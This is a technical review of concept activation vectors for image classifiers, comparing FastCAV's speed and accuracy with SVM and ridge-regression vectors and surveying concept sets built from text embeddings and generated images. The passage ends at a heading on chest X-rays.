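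The formulas differ when labels are not binary. If people rate how striped each picture is on a scale from 0 to 1, the covariance formula uses the whole scale, while a difference of means requires first dividing the pictures into two groups. Pahde and colleagues mention that the regression can also include prior knowledge, such as a constraint that most of the vector's entries are zero, which would change the direction.

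Some other fast methods look similar but give different vectors. Zaigrajew and colleagues include a difference of medians, which takes the median of each activation separately and so limits the effect of outliers. Medians cannot be computed from running totals. They also include Linear Artificial Tomography, which pairs each concept example with a random one, scales every difference to unit length and takes the first principal component. Without the scaling, the average of these differences would be $m_c - m_r$, however the examples are paired.

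### How much time it saves

Schmalwasser and colleagues report that FastCAV was 46.4 times as fast as SVM-CAV on average and 63.6 times at most. These figures fit their measurements at the pre-final layers, where the rounded times give an average ratio of 47 and a maximum of 60. Averaging over several layers of each network gives ratios between 36 and 123. The table shows FastCAV's speedup in each set of measurements, including the smaller rerun with more kinds of classifier.

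| Network | SVM, pre-final layer | SVM, layer average | SVM, smaller rerun | Ridge, smaller rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 58 | 112 | 105 | 31 |
| ResNet50 | 46 | 123 | 182 | 20 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 33 | 49 | 61 | 37 |
| RegNetY | 51 | – | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 51 | 46 | 170 | 29 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 37 | 36 | 57 | 36 |
| EVA-G/14 | 60 | 53 | 62 | 38 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 41 | 49 | 64 | 38 |

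RegNetY has no layer average because the SVM fits would have taken more than four days, and its entries in the rerun seem to mix different layers. Some of the other ratios are rough. FastCAV's time for ViT-B/16 in the rerun is 0.005 seconds, so the ratio could be anywhere from 155 to 189 because of rounding alone. For ResNet50's pre-final layer, the standard deviation of FastCAV's time (0.84 seconds) is larger than the mean (0.3 seconds).

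FastCAV has a smaller speed advantage over ridge regression, but it is still at least 20 times as fast. In the chest X-ray test, FastCAV took 0.006 seconds per vector, which made it about 73 times as fast as the SVM and about 1,000 times as fast as sparse logistic regression.

The ratio depends mainly on how many passes gradient descent makes and how much computation each pass takes, so a ratio of a few dozen is plausible. Earlier layers may need more passes, which would explain the high layer averages for ResNet50 and Inception-v3.

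FastCAV's absolute times support the suspicion that the main comparison timed batches of vectors. For EVA-G/14, FastCAV takes 4.7 seconds in that comparison and 0.018 seconds in the rerun. The shorter time is about what one would expect for a single vector, since the activations of 120 images take up 334 megabytes in single precision, and a processor that reads 20 gigabytes a second would read them in 0.017 seconds.

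These times also appear to leave out the forward passes that produce the activations, though Schmalwasser and colleagues do not say so outright. They computed the CAVs on CPUs only, and EVA-G/14, which has about a billion parameters, needs on the order of a trillion operations per image at its input size. Even if 4,680 forward passes were divided among all 1,440 vectors, each vector would account for more than three images, far too many for 48 processor cores to process in 0.018 seconds.

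Forward passes take the same time for every method, so the gain for a whole study is smaller than the gain for the vectors alone. If the forward passes take time *F*, and the study needs *K* vectors at $t_{\text{SVM}}$ or $t_{\text{fast}}$ each, the overall gain is

$$\frac{F + K\,t_{\text{SVM}}}{F + K\,t_{\text{fast}}}.$$

The next table applies this to ResNet50, assuming 100 images per second, 60 images per set and the same fitting time at every layer. The low estimate assumes that the reported times of 13.8 and 0.3 seconds each cover 60 vectors, so one vector takes 0.23 or 0.005 seconds. The high estimate assumes that each reported time is for one vector.

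| Study | Vectors | Forward passes | Overall gain, low estimate | Overall gain, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 concept, 1 random set, 1 layer | 1 | 1.2 s | 1.2 | 10 |
| 48 concepts, 30 random sets, 1 layer | 1,440 | 47 s | 7 | 42 |
| 48 concepts, 500 random sets, 1 layer | 24,000 | 5.5 min | 13 | 44 |
| 48 concepts, 100 random sets, 4 layers, 90 checkpoints | 1,728,000 | 2.2 h | 24 | 45 |

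The last row resembles an experiment in which Schmalwasser and colleagues followed texture concepts through the training of a ResNet50, computing vectors at four layers after every epoch. On the low estimate, the workload in that row would take 4.7 days with the SVM and 4.6 hours with FastCAV. For a single concept at one layer, FastCAV would save less than a quarter of a second on the same estimate. Computing TCAV scores adds time for the gradients, which is also the same for both methods and so lowers the overall speedup further.

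With the dot-product shortcut for ridge regression, the study with 1,440 vectors at one layer takes roughly twice as long as it does using FastCAV with stored averages. The forward passes take 47 seconds with either method. Computing the vectors then takes about a minute on one core with ridge regression, and about a tenth of a second with FastCAV at the same processing speed. The extra minute may be acceptable to someone who wants a trained classifier.

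### When a classifier finds the same direction

Schmalwasser and colleagues also argue theoretically that FastCAV and a linear SVM should agree. They connect the difference of means to Fisher's linear discriminant, the two-class form of LDA, and then connect that discriminant to the SVM.

If the spread within the sets is isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction, the matrix $S_w$ in the LDA formula is a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying $m_c - m_r$ by its inverse then only rescales the vector, so the discriminant points along the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues also assume Gaussian activations and sets of equal size, but this step needs neither assumption. Gaussian distributions with equal covariance matter for the further claim that no other boundary classifies more accurately when the two classes are equally common.

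The condition can hold only for the distribution the examples come from. With 120 examples in two sets, the measured $S_w$ has spread in only 118 directions, so it cannot be a multiple of the identity in a space with 100,352 dimensions. FastCAV in effect assumes isotropic spread instead of estimating it.

The link to the SVM relies on Shashua (1999), *On the relationship between the Support Vector Machine for classification*, which showed that the SVM's boundary equals Fisher's discriminant computed on the support vectors alone. Support vectors are the examples that determine the SVM's solution, and all other examples have a weight of zero. If every example were a support vector, the SVM would therefore match Fisher's discriminant on the full data.

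Theoretical work by Muthukumar and colleagues (2021) and Hsu and colleagues (2021) suggests that the share of training examples that are support vectors grows with the number of dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues checked this at the pre-final layers of seven networks. For each of 40 concepts, they used 50 concept images and 50 random ones, and they drew the random set 30 times.

| Network | *d* | Concept images that were support vectors | Random images that were support vectors |
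|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100,352 | 77.1% | 98.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 151,296 | 73.3% | 78.9% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 196,608 | 52.3% | 90.4% |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 328,960 | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| EVA-G/14 | 812,416 | 78.7% | 90.6% |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 1,049,600 | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| RegNetY | 1,064,448 | 78.0% | 97.7% |

Most examples were indeed support vectors, but this does not establish that the SVM and FastCAV find the same direction. The SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of examples, and the weights of the concept examples add up to the same total as those of the random examples. After dividing by this total,

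$$w \propto \sum_{i \in \text{concept}} \beta_i a_i - \sum_{j \in \text{random}} \gamma_j a_j,$$

where the $\beta_i$ are at least zero and add up to 1, and so do the $\gamma_j$. The SVM therefore also computes a difference between two averages, but it chooses how much each example counts. The directions coincide if all weights within a set are equal. The percentages in the table tell us how many weights are above zero, but not how equal they are.

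In the striped-picture example, the SVM-CAV is 45 degrees away from the mean-difference vector, even though every picture is a support vector. All six pictures lie on the SVM's margin, with scores of +1 or −1. From dark to bright, give the striped pictures weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random ones 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The weighted averages are then (3.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 2.5), and their difference is (1, −1), which is the SVM's direction.

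The two halves of the argument also require conflicting conditions. When an SVM with a weak penalty separates the sets completely, its support vectors all lie on the margin, so those within each set have identical scores and no spread along *w*. Fisher's criterion, which measures the gap between the sets relative to their spread, is then unbounded in that direction, consistent with Shashua's result. Isotropic spread would require the support vectors to vary as much along *w* as along any other direction. They can meet both conditions only if the support vectors within each set are identical. Each result can be exact on its own, but combining them gives only a heuristic.

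The geometry of high-dimensional noise gives a better reason to expect agreement, but the argument assumes isotropic noise, and real activations evidently vary much more in some directions than in others. With isotropic Gaussian noise in 100,352 dimensions, the noise in any two examples would be almost perpendicular and of almost equal length. The SVM would then give nearly equal weights within each set, and its vector would point almost exactly along the difference of means. Nearly every example would also be a support vector. For ConvNeXt-XXL, however, only 52% of concept images were support vectors, and the measured agreement between the two vectors averaged only between 0.68 and 0.89 at the pre-final layers. Part of the disagreement may come from the SVM solver.

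Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that concept images are less often support vectors because images with a shared concept have more compact activations. A difference in overall spread would affect the argument little, because the pooled spread of two isotropic sets is still isotropic. The vector computed from averages and the trained vector point in different directions when the activations spread more along some axes than others.

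A strong penalty can bring the two methods together even then. In ridge regression, a large λ makes the term λ*I* dominate the matrix $X^\top X + \lambda I$, so its inverse does little more than rescale. Schnoor and colleagues use this to show that ridge regression approaches the pattern-based CAV for sets of equal size, and their experiments on synthetic data fit the result. If the regression includes an unpenalised offset, the same limit holds for unequal sets. For the striped example with the global mean subtracted, the solution is proportional to

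$$(4 + \lambda,\; -4).$$

With no penalty, this is the SVM's direction, 45 degrees from the difference of means. The angle falls to 27 degrees for λ = 4 and to 6 degrees for λ = 36. A linear SVM behaves similarly. If the two sets are the same size and the penalty is so strong that no example reaches the margin, all examples have the same weight and the vector is exactly the mean difference. The angle between FastCAV's vector and a trained classifier's vector therefore depends partly on the penalty setting, which studies do not always report.

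### What correlated noise does

Suppose that a concept raises the first of two activations by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so the difference of means is $\delta = (1, 0)$. Within each set, each activation has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Assume also that the distributions are Gaussian, the classes are equally common and the averages are known, so there is no sampling error.

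The within-set covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and Fisher's discriminant, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, points along (1, −0.8). Its cosine with the difference of means is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.64} = 0.78$. For any direction *w* with the boundary halfway between the averages, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{2\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right),$$

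where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is 1 for both vectors. Along (1, 0) the variance is 1, which gives Φ(0.5), or 69%. Along (1, −0.8) the variance is only 0.36, which gives Φ(0.83), or 80%.

The shared noise is a distractor, like brightness in the striped pictures. Subtracting 0.8 times the second activation from the first removes almost two thirds of the variance without changing the gap between the averages. The table shows what happens as the correlation changes.

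| Correlation | Fisher's discriminant | Cosine with mean difference | Accuracy, discriminant | Accuracy, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.89 | 72% | 69% |
| 0.8 | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 80% | 69% |
| 0.95 | (1, −0.95) | 0.72 | 95% | 69% |
| 0.99 | (1, −0.99) | 0.71 | 99.98% | 69% |

Raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.99 hardly changes the cosine but makes the discriminant almost perfect. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 or 0.8 can therefore differ in accuracy by a small amount or a very large one.

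Correlation does not always make the two directions differ. If the concept raised both activations equally, the difference of means would be (1, 1), the direction in which this noise has its largest variance. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ would then shorten the vector without changing its direction. The two directions are the same exactly when the difference of means is an eigenvector of the within-set covariance matrix. Isotropic spread guarantees this, but many other shapes also allow it.

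In higher dimensions the angle can be much larger. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along any direction, the cosine between the two vectors can be as low as $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1 + \kappa)$. This minimum is 0.6 for κ = 9, as in the example with correlation 0.8, and about 0.2 for κ = 100. It is reached only when the difference of means lies at a particular angle to the noise, so it is a lower bound rather than a typical value.

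Pahde and colleagues proved a related result for logistic regression and SVMs. They start with independent noise of variance σ² in two activations and add further noise along a single line at an angle τ. Among vectors with the same first entry, the one with the least noise has a second entry of

$$-\frac{\sin\tau\,\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

times the first. For τ = 45° and σ² = 0.125, this is −0.8 again. They show that logistic regression has a better expected fit along the tilted vector than along the true concept direction, and that an SVM with enough examples has a larger expected margin there. They consider the tilt an error because it makes the vector less faithful to the concept.

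Something similar may happen in real networks. After one layer of ViT-B/16, Schmalwasser and colleagues found a concept that the SVM recognised with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with only 55%. They believe that such cases violate the isotropic Gaussian assumption, and that the set averages lie close together relative to the spread of the sets. When FastCAV scores near chance, it is worth fitting a ridge classifier before concluding that the network has not learned the concept.

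## Vectors from text or generated images

Computing a vector from averages takes a fraction of a second, but someone still has to find the striped photographs. At ten seconds per picture, a concept set of 60 takes ten minutes, longer than any of the SVM fits timed above. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Concept*, call this collection the laborious step of the procedure. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, point out that it is even harder in medicine, where clinicians have to provide the labels. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023) adds that hand-picked sets can bring human bias into the vector. An analyst can avoid the search by using a model that already links words to images, or one that generates images from a description.

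### A map between two networks

CLIP maps images and text into a shared space, where a picture and its caption have similar embeddings (lists of numbers). The text embedding of "striped" is therefore a concept vector in CLIP's space, but not in the space of the network under study. Passing a large collection of unlabelled pictures through both networks gives enough data to learn how the two spaces correspond.

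Let *z(x)* be CLIP's embedding of image *x*, and *f(x)* the target network's activations as before. In the fuller account of the method, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fit a matrix *W* and an offset *b* on the training images of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They minimise the average of

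$$\lVert W^\top f(x) + b - z(x) \rVert^2.$$

The vector *q* for a new concept is the average of the text embeddings produced by inserting the concept phrase into templates such as "a photo of {}". An image's score for the concept is the cosine similarity between its mapped activations and *q*.

This map takes images into CLIP's space and leaves the phrase where it is. The reverse map worked less well, possibly because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than those of most networks they studied. The same *W* can still supply a direction for TCAV, because the score before normalisation is

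$$q \cdot (W^\top f(x) + b) = (Wq) \cdot f(x) + q \cdot b.$$

*Wq* has one entry per activation and serves as a classifier's weight vector. It equals the weight vector obtained by regressing CLIP's score $q \cdot z(x)$ on the activations. The map in effect provides a linear classifier for every possible phrase, with CLIP's scores in place of human labels. Like other regression weights, *Wq* can deviate from the concept's direction to cancel distractors.

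TextCAVs, the method of Nicolson and colleagues, uses the reverse map despite its weaker results in the earlier work. They train one linear layer *h* from CLIP's space to the target's and another, *g*, back again. On images, they penalise the distance between $h(z(x))$ and $f(x)$ and between $g(f(x))$ and $z(x)$. The target network cannot read text, so a phrase has no true activations to compare with. They therefore add a cycle loss, which includes the term

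$$\lVert g(h(q)) - q \rVert,$$

so that a text embedding should survive the trip to the target's space and back. The CAV is then *h(q)*. This predicts activations from a description, much as the pattern-based CAV predicts them from a label, so it may be less prone to tilt, but Nicolson and colleagues do not test that.

They work only at the penultimate layer, where a single linear layer leads to the class outputs. The gradient there is the same for every image, so the analyst needs no class images. A TCAV score could therefore only be 0 or 1, so they rank concepts by the size of the sensitivity instead.

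Two methods from 2026 compute the vector in a model that already takes text as input, so they need no map. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) averages CLIP's embeddings of several captions per concept and subtracts the mean embedding of a large set of captions. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes the activations that a concept's name produces at a given layer and subtracts the average over 100 baseline words. Both subtractions remove what all phrases have in common, as subtracting the random set's mean does in a mean-difference vector. Neither method gives a vector for an ordinary image classifier, which still needs a map.

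### How well text vectors work

Moayeri and colleagues test their vectors mainly by classifying images with class names alone. With 17 broad categories, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. When they used a ResNet50 to score images for 28 attributes, an image with the attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time on average. On handwritten digits, though, most networks scored barely above chance, and CLIP also did poorly. None of these tests compares text vectors with vectors made from photographs.

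TextCAVs has been tested on finding faults in networks. It came third in a competition to detect trojans, which are faults that the organisers had planted in image classifiers. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the entry ranked concepts by how much the sensitivity differed between the tampered network and the clean one. In a second test, Nicolson and colleagues removed patients from a chest X-ray collection until everyone left with a collapsed lung also had a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They trained one network on these data and another on the full collection, then ranked 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by each network's sensitivity to them. Of the 50 sentences ranked highest for collapsed lung, 44 mentioned support devices for the biased network, compared with 13 for the other.

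That is good evidence that text vectors can reveal a large bias. The 13 sentences are harder to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network may really rely on devices to some extent, that the map may be inaccurate, or that the gradients may be noisy. They say it is difficult to tell which explanation is right.

This method introduces some errors. CLIP's smaller version, ViT-B/16, has 512 dimensions, so a linear map from it reaches at most 512 of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet50's penultimate layer. If the network represents a concept outside that subspace, no phrase will produce the right vector. The map also returns a vector for any phrase, even if the target network never learned the concept. Low held-out accuracy would be a warning sign with photographs, but someone who has only text has nothing to test on. Moayeri and colleagues also observed that CLIP's text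 encoder often ignores negations, so "striped but not spotted" is a risky description.

### Training each vector on CLIP's scores

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, do without a general map and train each vector separately. They assemble 1,000 probe images per concept, half of them the images that CLIP scores highest for the phrase and half the lowest. The vector *v* then has to reproduce CLIP's scores on these images. With $s(x)$ for the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the phrase, the basic loss is the average of

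$$\big(\cos(v, f(x)) - s(x)\big)^2.$$

A graded score carries more information than a yes-or-no label, but on its own this loss made the vectors worse than ordinary CAVs. Cosines in the two spaces have different averages and spreads, so Huang and colleagues first rescale CLIP's scores:

$$\tilde s(x) = \frac{s(x) - \mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\,\sigma_{\text{target}} + \mu_{\text{target}}.$$

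The target's mean and standard deviation come from the cosines between pairs of probe images. If CLIP's scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and these cosines average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then a score of 0.26 becomes 0.70. As a result, *v* must have a cosine of about 0.50 with the average probe image. A classifier could account for that level with its offset, but here *v* itself has to contain some of what all images share, which also contributes to any sensitivity measured along *v*.

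Two further modules average over many prompts and give more weight to probe images whose similarity to real concept images varies little. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent on 468 Broden concepts for five of the nine networks.

| Network | Ordinary CAV | Text-to-concept | LG-CAV, basic loss | LG-CAV, all modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 77.5 |
| ResNet50 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
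| DenseNet-121 | 72.5 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 79.1 |
| VGG-13 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 66.0 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B | 65.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.5 |

The gain over the ordinary CAV is between 3 and 9 points. Huang and colleagues used ten real concept images and ten negative ones throughout, and added the usual classification loss to their own loss, so the gain doesn't come from replacing photographs with text. The results show that CLIP's scores help when photographs are scarce, but not how LG-CAV compares with a vector from 60 or 100 concept images. The paper's plots show ordinary CAVs improving as the sets grow.

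They also report that the cosine between a concept's vector and the gradient of a class with a similar name rises from 0.06 to 0.25 on ResNet18. I expect some of this increase comes from the design alone, because the probe images CLIP scores highest for a phrase will often be pictures of the matching class.

The test of the version that uses no photographs of the concept was weaker. For each of 40 written descriptions, such as "a bird animal with thick neck and rounded wings", Huang and colleagues took the 50 test images that CLIP matched best to the description and counted how many were among the 100 that scored highest along the vector. The share was between 73% and 86%, compared with about 5% for random vectors. The vectors therefore reproduce CLIP's matches well, but the test did not check whether those matches were correct.

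LG-CAV is also less accurate at intermediate layers. On ResNet18, its accuracy with all modules falls from 77.5% at the last layer to 71.0% at an intermediate one, where the ordinary CAV reaches 64.7%. Huang and colleagues report that training at such layers takes a lot of computation because of their larger dimension. Each pass covers 1,000 probe images instead of 20 examples, so LG-CAV reduces the work of collecting images but not the computation needed for fitting.

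### Concept sets from an image generator

A text-to-image model can supply the concept images while the rest of the standard procedure stays the same. In *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) generate images from a descriptive prompt, use a model that embeds both text and images to help discard faulty ones, and train a CAV on the rest. They then measure its cosine similarity to a CAV from real photographs. The table shows the results for six of their 34 concepts and the average over all 34, using versions of the generator Stable Diffusion (SD).

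| Concept | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5, fine-tuned | SD XL | SD XL Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloister | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Honeycombed | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Striped | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Taxi sign | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Fin | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Pen | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Average of 34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Two vectors from different sets of real photographs also differ a little, so a similarity of 1 is not a realistic target. Campi and colleagues report a similarity among real sets of 0.94 for honeycombed, which the generated images nearly match, and 0.93 for taxi sign, which is far above what any generator achieved. They conclude that simple concepts such as textures work best, but this doesn't always hold, since cloister does better than striped with three of the four generators.

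Fine-tuning the generator on a few real images helps most where the original generator did badly. However, it requires collecting some real images, which using a generator was meant to avoid. If the same images were also used to compute the reference vector, part of the improved agreement would come from the shared data.

A follow-up from largely the same group had less encouraging results. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) generated 200 images for each of 41 concepts with three newer models, without fine-tuning, and compared the vectors in four image classifiers. The average cosine was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The 2025 and 2026 studies used different concept lists, so the drop does not show that newer generators are worse, but better-looking images evidently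 still don't produce closely matching vectors.

One reason is that generated images vary less than real ones. At every set size, vectors from two sets of generated images were more similar to each other than vectors from two sets of real images. The generated images would therefore score better on stability, even though they cover less of the range of ways the concept appears in the world.

Generated pictures may also share a style, and the style can enter the vector. Astolfi and colleagues use the same negative images for both vectors. If generation shifts the average activation by an amount *r* times as long as the concept's own shift, and at a right angle to it, the cosine between the two vectors is

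$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}.$$

A cosine of 0.54 then corresponds to *r* = 1.6, so the mismatch would be larger than the concept itself. Some of the mismatch will come from missing variety or a misread prompt rather than from style. An analyst could cancel the shared style by generating the random set with the same model.

The differences also affect the explanations. When Astolfi and colleagues computed importance scores with Visual-TCAV, replacing real concept images with generated ones changed a score by about 0.04 on average. For comparison, they also used an image editor to remove the concept from the class images, which should lower the score. It fell by 0.031 on average with vectors from real images, but only by 0.013 to 0.016, about half as much, with vectors from generated ones.

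### One-time cost and cost per concept

| Method | One-time cost | Cost per new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Random sets | Collecting the images, then a fit |
| Text and a map | Running a large image collection through both networks, fitting the map | Embedding a phrase |
| LG-CAV | Running a pool of images through both networks | Choosing 1,000 probe images, then a longer fit |
| Generated images | Setting up the generator, random sets | Generating the images, then a fit |

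Moayeri and colleagues report that embedding a batch of thousands of short phrases takes seconds. Astolfi and colleagues needed 5 to 10 minutes on a single consumer graphics card to generate one concept set. They paid about $150 for the images from GPT-Image-1, including the edited class images, or less than $4 per concept. At these generation speeds, replacing the SVM with FastCAV saves little time unless the analyst reuses each concept set with many random sets or layers.

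If the map takes time *F* to learn, and using a set of images takes time *c* per concept, the map saves time once the number of concepts exceeds *F*/*c*. Neither paper on maps gives a run time, but it can be estimated from the number of images. The next table assumes 100 images a second through each network, as in the earlier examples, and ignores the much shorter time needed to fit the linear layers. Nicolson and colleagues trained on 20% of ImageNet for 20 epochs, so the total depends heavily on whether the program stores the activations or recomputes them in every epoch.

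| Training of the map | Time | Break-even at 10 minutes per concept | Break-even at 5 minutes per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of ImageNet, activations stored | 1.4 hours | 9 concepts | 18 concepts |
| All of ImageNet, activations stored | 7.1 hours | 43 concepts | 86 concepts |
| 20% of ImageNet, recomputed for 20 epochs | 28.5 hours | 171 concepts | 342 concepts |

The ten-minute column also applies to a hand-collected set of 60 photographs, at a guessed ten seconds each. Training the map is mostly computation that needs no attention, so an analyst who cares more about working hours than machine hours would break even sooner. Each new target network needs its own map, but the CLIP embeddings of the training images can stay the same.

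These figures don't include the time needed to check the vectors. Testing each text vector on 20 real photographs would take another 200 seconds per concept, which would raise the break-even point in the first row from 9 to 13 concepts. The extra time seems worthwhile, since without some real examples the analyst cannot tell a good text vector from a meaningless one.

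## Accuracy of fast vectors and of the explanations built on them

In the comparison that supplied the main timings, Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured the vectors' accuracy on held-out photographs, using eight image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Broden has 120 pictures of each of its 48 texture concepts. For each concept, they drew 60 pictures once as the concept set and took test pictures from the other 60. The 30 random sets and the random test examples came from ImageNet.

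The table gives held-out accuracy in percent, and the agreement between the two methods' vectors.

| Network | FastCAV, layer average | SVM, layer average | Agreement, layer average | FastCAV, pre-final layer | SVM, pre-final layer | Agreement, pre-final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95 | 93 | 0.90 | 95 | 95 | 0.82 |
| ResNet50 | 89 | 87 | 0.84 | 98 | 98 | 0.78 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 90 | 93 | 0.81 | 96 | 98 | 0.82 |
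| RegNetY | 90 | – | – | 97 | 98 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82 | 81 | 0.82 | 87 | 85 | 0.85 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 87 | 86 | 0.86 | 94 | 92 | 0.89 |
| EVA-G/14 | 88 | 86 | 0.89 | 95 | 94 | 0.85 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 89 | 88 | 0.84 | 93 | 95 | 0.75 |

Averaged over layers, FastCAV was one or two points more accurate than the SVM on six of the seven networks with results for both methods, and three points less accurate on ConvNeXt-XXL. At the pre-final layers, it was more accurate on three networks, less accurate on three and equally accurate on two, and the differences average zero. On this evidence, replacing the SVM with FastCAV does not reduce average accuracy.

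The vectors differ more in direction than in accuracy. A cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 26 to 36 degrees. At RegNetY's pre-final layer, the vectors are 48 degrees apart even though their accuracies are 97% and 98%.

Some of the agreement figures may also be too high for single vectors. Let *A* and *B* be the squared lengths of the average FastCAV vector and the average SVM-CAV over the random sets. If the agreement is an average over pairs of unit vectors computed from the same examples, it cannot be larger than

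$$\sqrt{AB} + \sqrt{(1-A)(1-B)}.$$

For ConvNeXt-XXL's pre-final layer, the reported agreement is 0.82, which exceeds the limit of 0.78 calculated from the reported stability figures (*A* = 0.86 and *B* = 0.24). The agreement for EVA-G/14 also exceeds its limit, by 0.01. Perhaps Schmalwasser and colleagues averaged the vectors over random sets before comparing them, which would remove some of the noise and raise the cosine.

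### Vectors with large accuracy differences

Averages can hide large differences in both directions, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared accuracies vector by vector. FastCAV was more accurate in 43.6% of cases, the SVM was more accurate in 36.9%, and they tied in 19.5%. Many of these differences must be noise. If the test used 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, the measured accuracy of a vector with a true accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

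Noise of that size cannot explain gaps of more than 25 points, which occurred in 2.8% of cases. FastCAV led by that much in 1.8% of cases and the SVM in 1%. The seven networks with full SVM results have 49 layers in total, which makes about 70,000 vectors, so FastCAV was more than 25 points behind on roughly 700 of them. These may come from only a few concepts, since each concept set is paired with 30 random sets. If FastCAV failed with all 30 each time, the 700 vectors would come from about 23 combinations of concept and layer. ViT-B/16 affects these percentages more than any other network because it has 13 of the 49 layers.

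The one failure they describe in detail is the ViT-B/16 concept mentioned earlier, which FastCAV recognised in encoder layer 10 with 55% accuracy and the SVM with 95%.

The SVM can also miss a concept that FastCAV detects, and large accuracy gaps in FastCAV's favour were almost twice as common as large gaps in the SVM's favour. Schmalwasser and colleagues don't explain those cases. Gradient descent may have stopped too early, or the penalty may have been unsuitable for those activations. Accuracy near chance from either method is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

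### A stronger baseline

The comparison with other trained classifiers gives different results. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the following accuracies, in percent, in the smaller rerun that also produced the ridge regression timings.

| Network | FastCAV | SVM | Ridge | Logistic | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95 | 93 | 89 | 89 | 76 |
| ResNet50 | 89 | 87 | 93 | 92 | 72 |
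| ConvNeXt-XXL | 92 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 90 |
| RegNetY | 97 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 89 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 88 | 87 | 89 | 89 | 82 |
| EVA-G/14 | 89 | 88 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 90 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 79 |

Ridge regression was more accurate than FastCAV on six of the eight networks, though by only one point on four of them. (The RegNetY row is doubtful because its entries seem to mix different layers.) On ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-XXL the gap was four points. FastCAV misclassified 8% of the test pictures on ConvNeXt-XXL, twice the 4% that ridge regression misclassified. FastCAV was one point better on ViT-B/16 and six points better on Inception-v3. Averaged over all eight networks, ridge regression was ahead by 0.6 points.

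The standard deviations in this experiment range from 3 to 21 points, and most are larger than the gaps between FastCAV and ridge regression. The gaps could still be consistent across concepts, because the standard deviations include the differences between easy and hard concepts, which affect all methods. For example, if ridge regression scored 96% on an easy concept and 71% on a hard one, and FastCAV scored 95% and 70%, the gap would be one point both times despite the large spread. Checking for consistency requires the difference for each concept, but the published breakdown of differences covers only FastCAV and the SVM.

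Ridge regression may do worse on Inception-v3 mostly because of its penalty setting. Schnoor and colleagues showed that ridge regression approaches the mean-difference direction as the penalty grows. A search that included very large penalties could therefore choose a vector close to FastCAV's when that vector classified better, and a smaller penalty otherwise. This would probably recover most of the six points, but it requires extra fits.

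LDA was the least accurate method on seven networks but the most accurate on ViT-B/16, the network with the failure described above. It beat FastCAV there by six points. Unlike FastCAV, LDA accounts for correlated variation within the sets, which may matter more on this network. But ridge regression also accounts for it and reached only 82%, so the settings of the two programs probably contributed.

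Schmalwasser and colleagues claim in their abstract that FastCAV's vectors "maintain similar performance", which is true compared with the SVM they ran. An analyst who uses FastCAV instead of ridge regression should expect to gain or lose a point on most networks and lose about four on some. A one-point difference would rarely change which concepts someone considers learned, but ridge regression would be better for studying borderline concepts in ResNet50.

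### Chest X-rays

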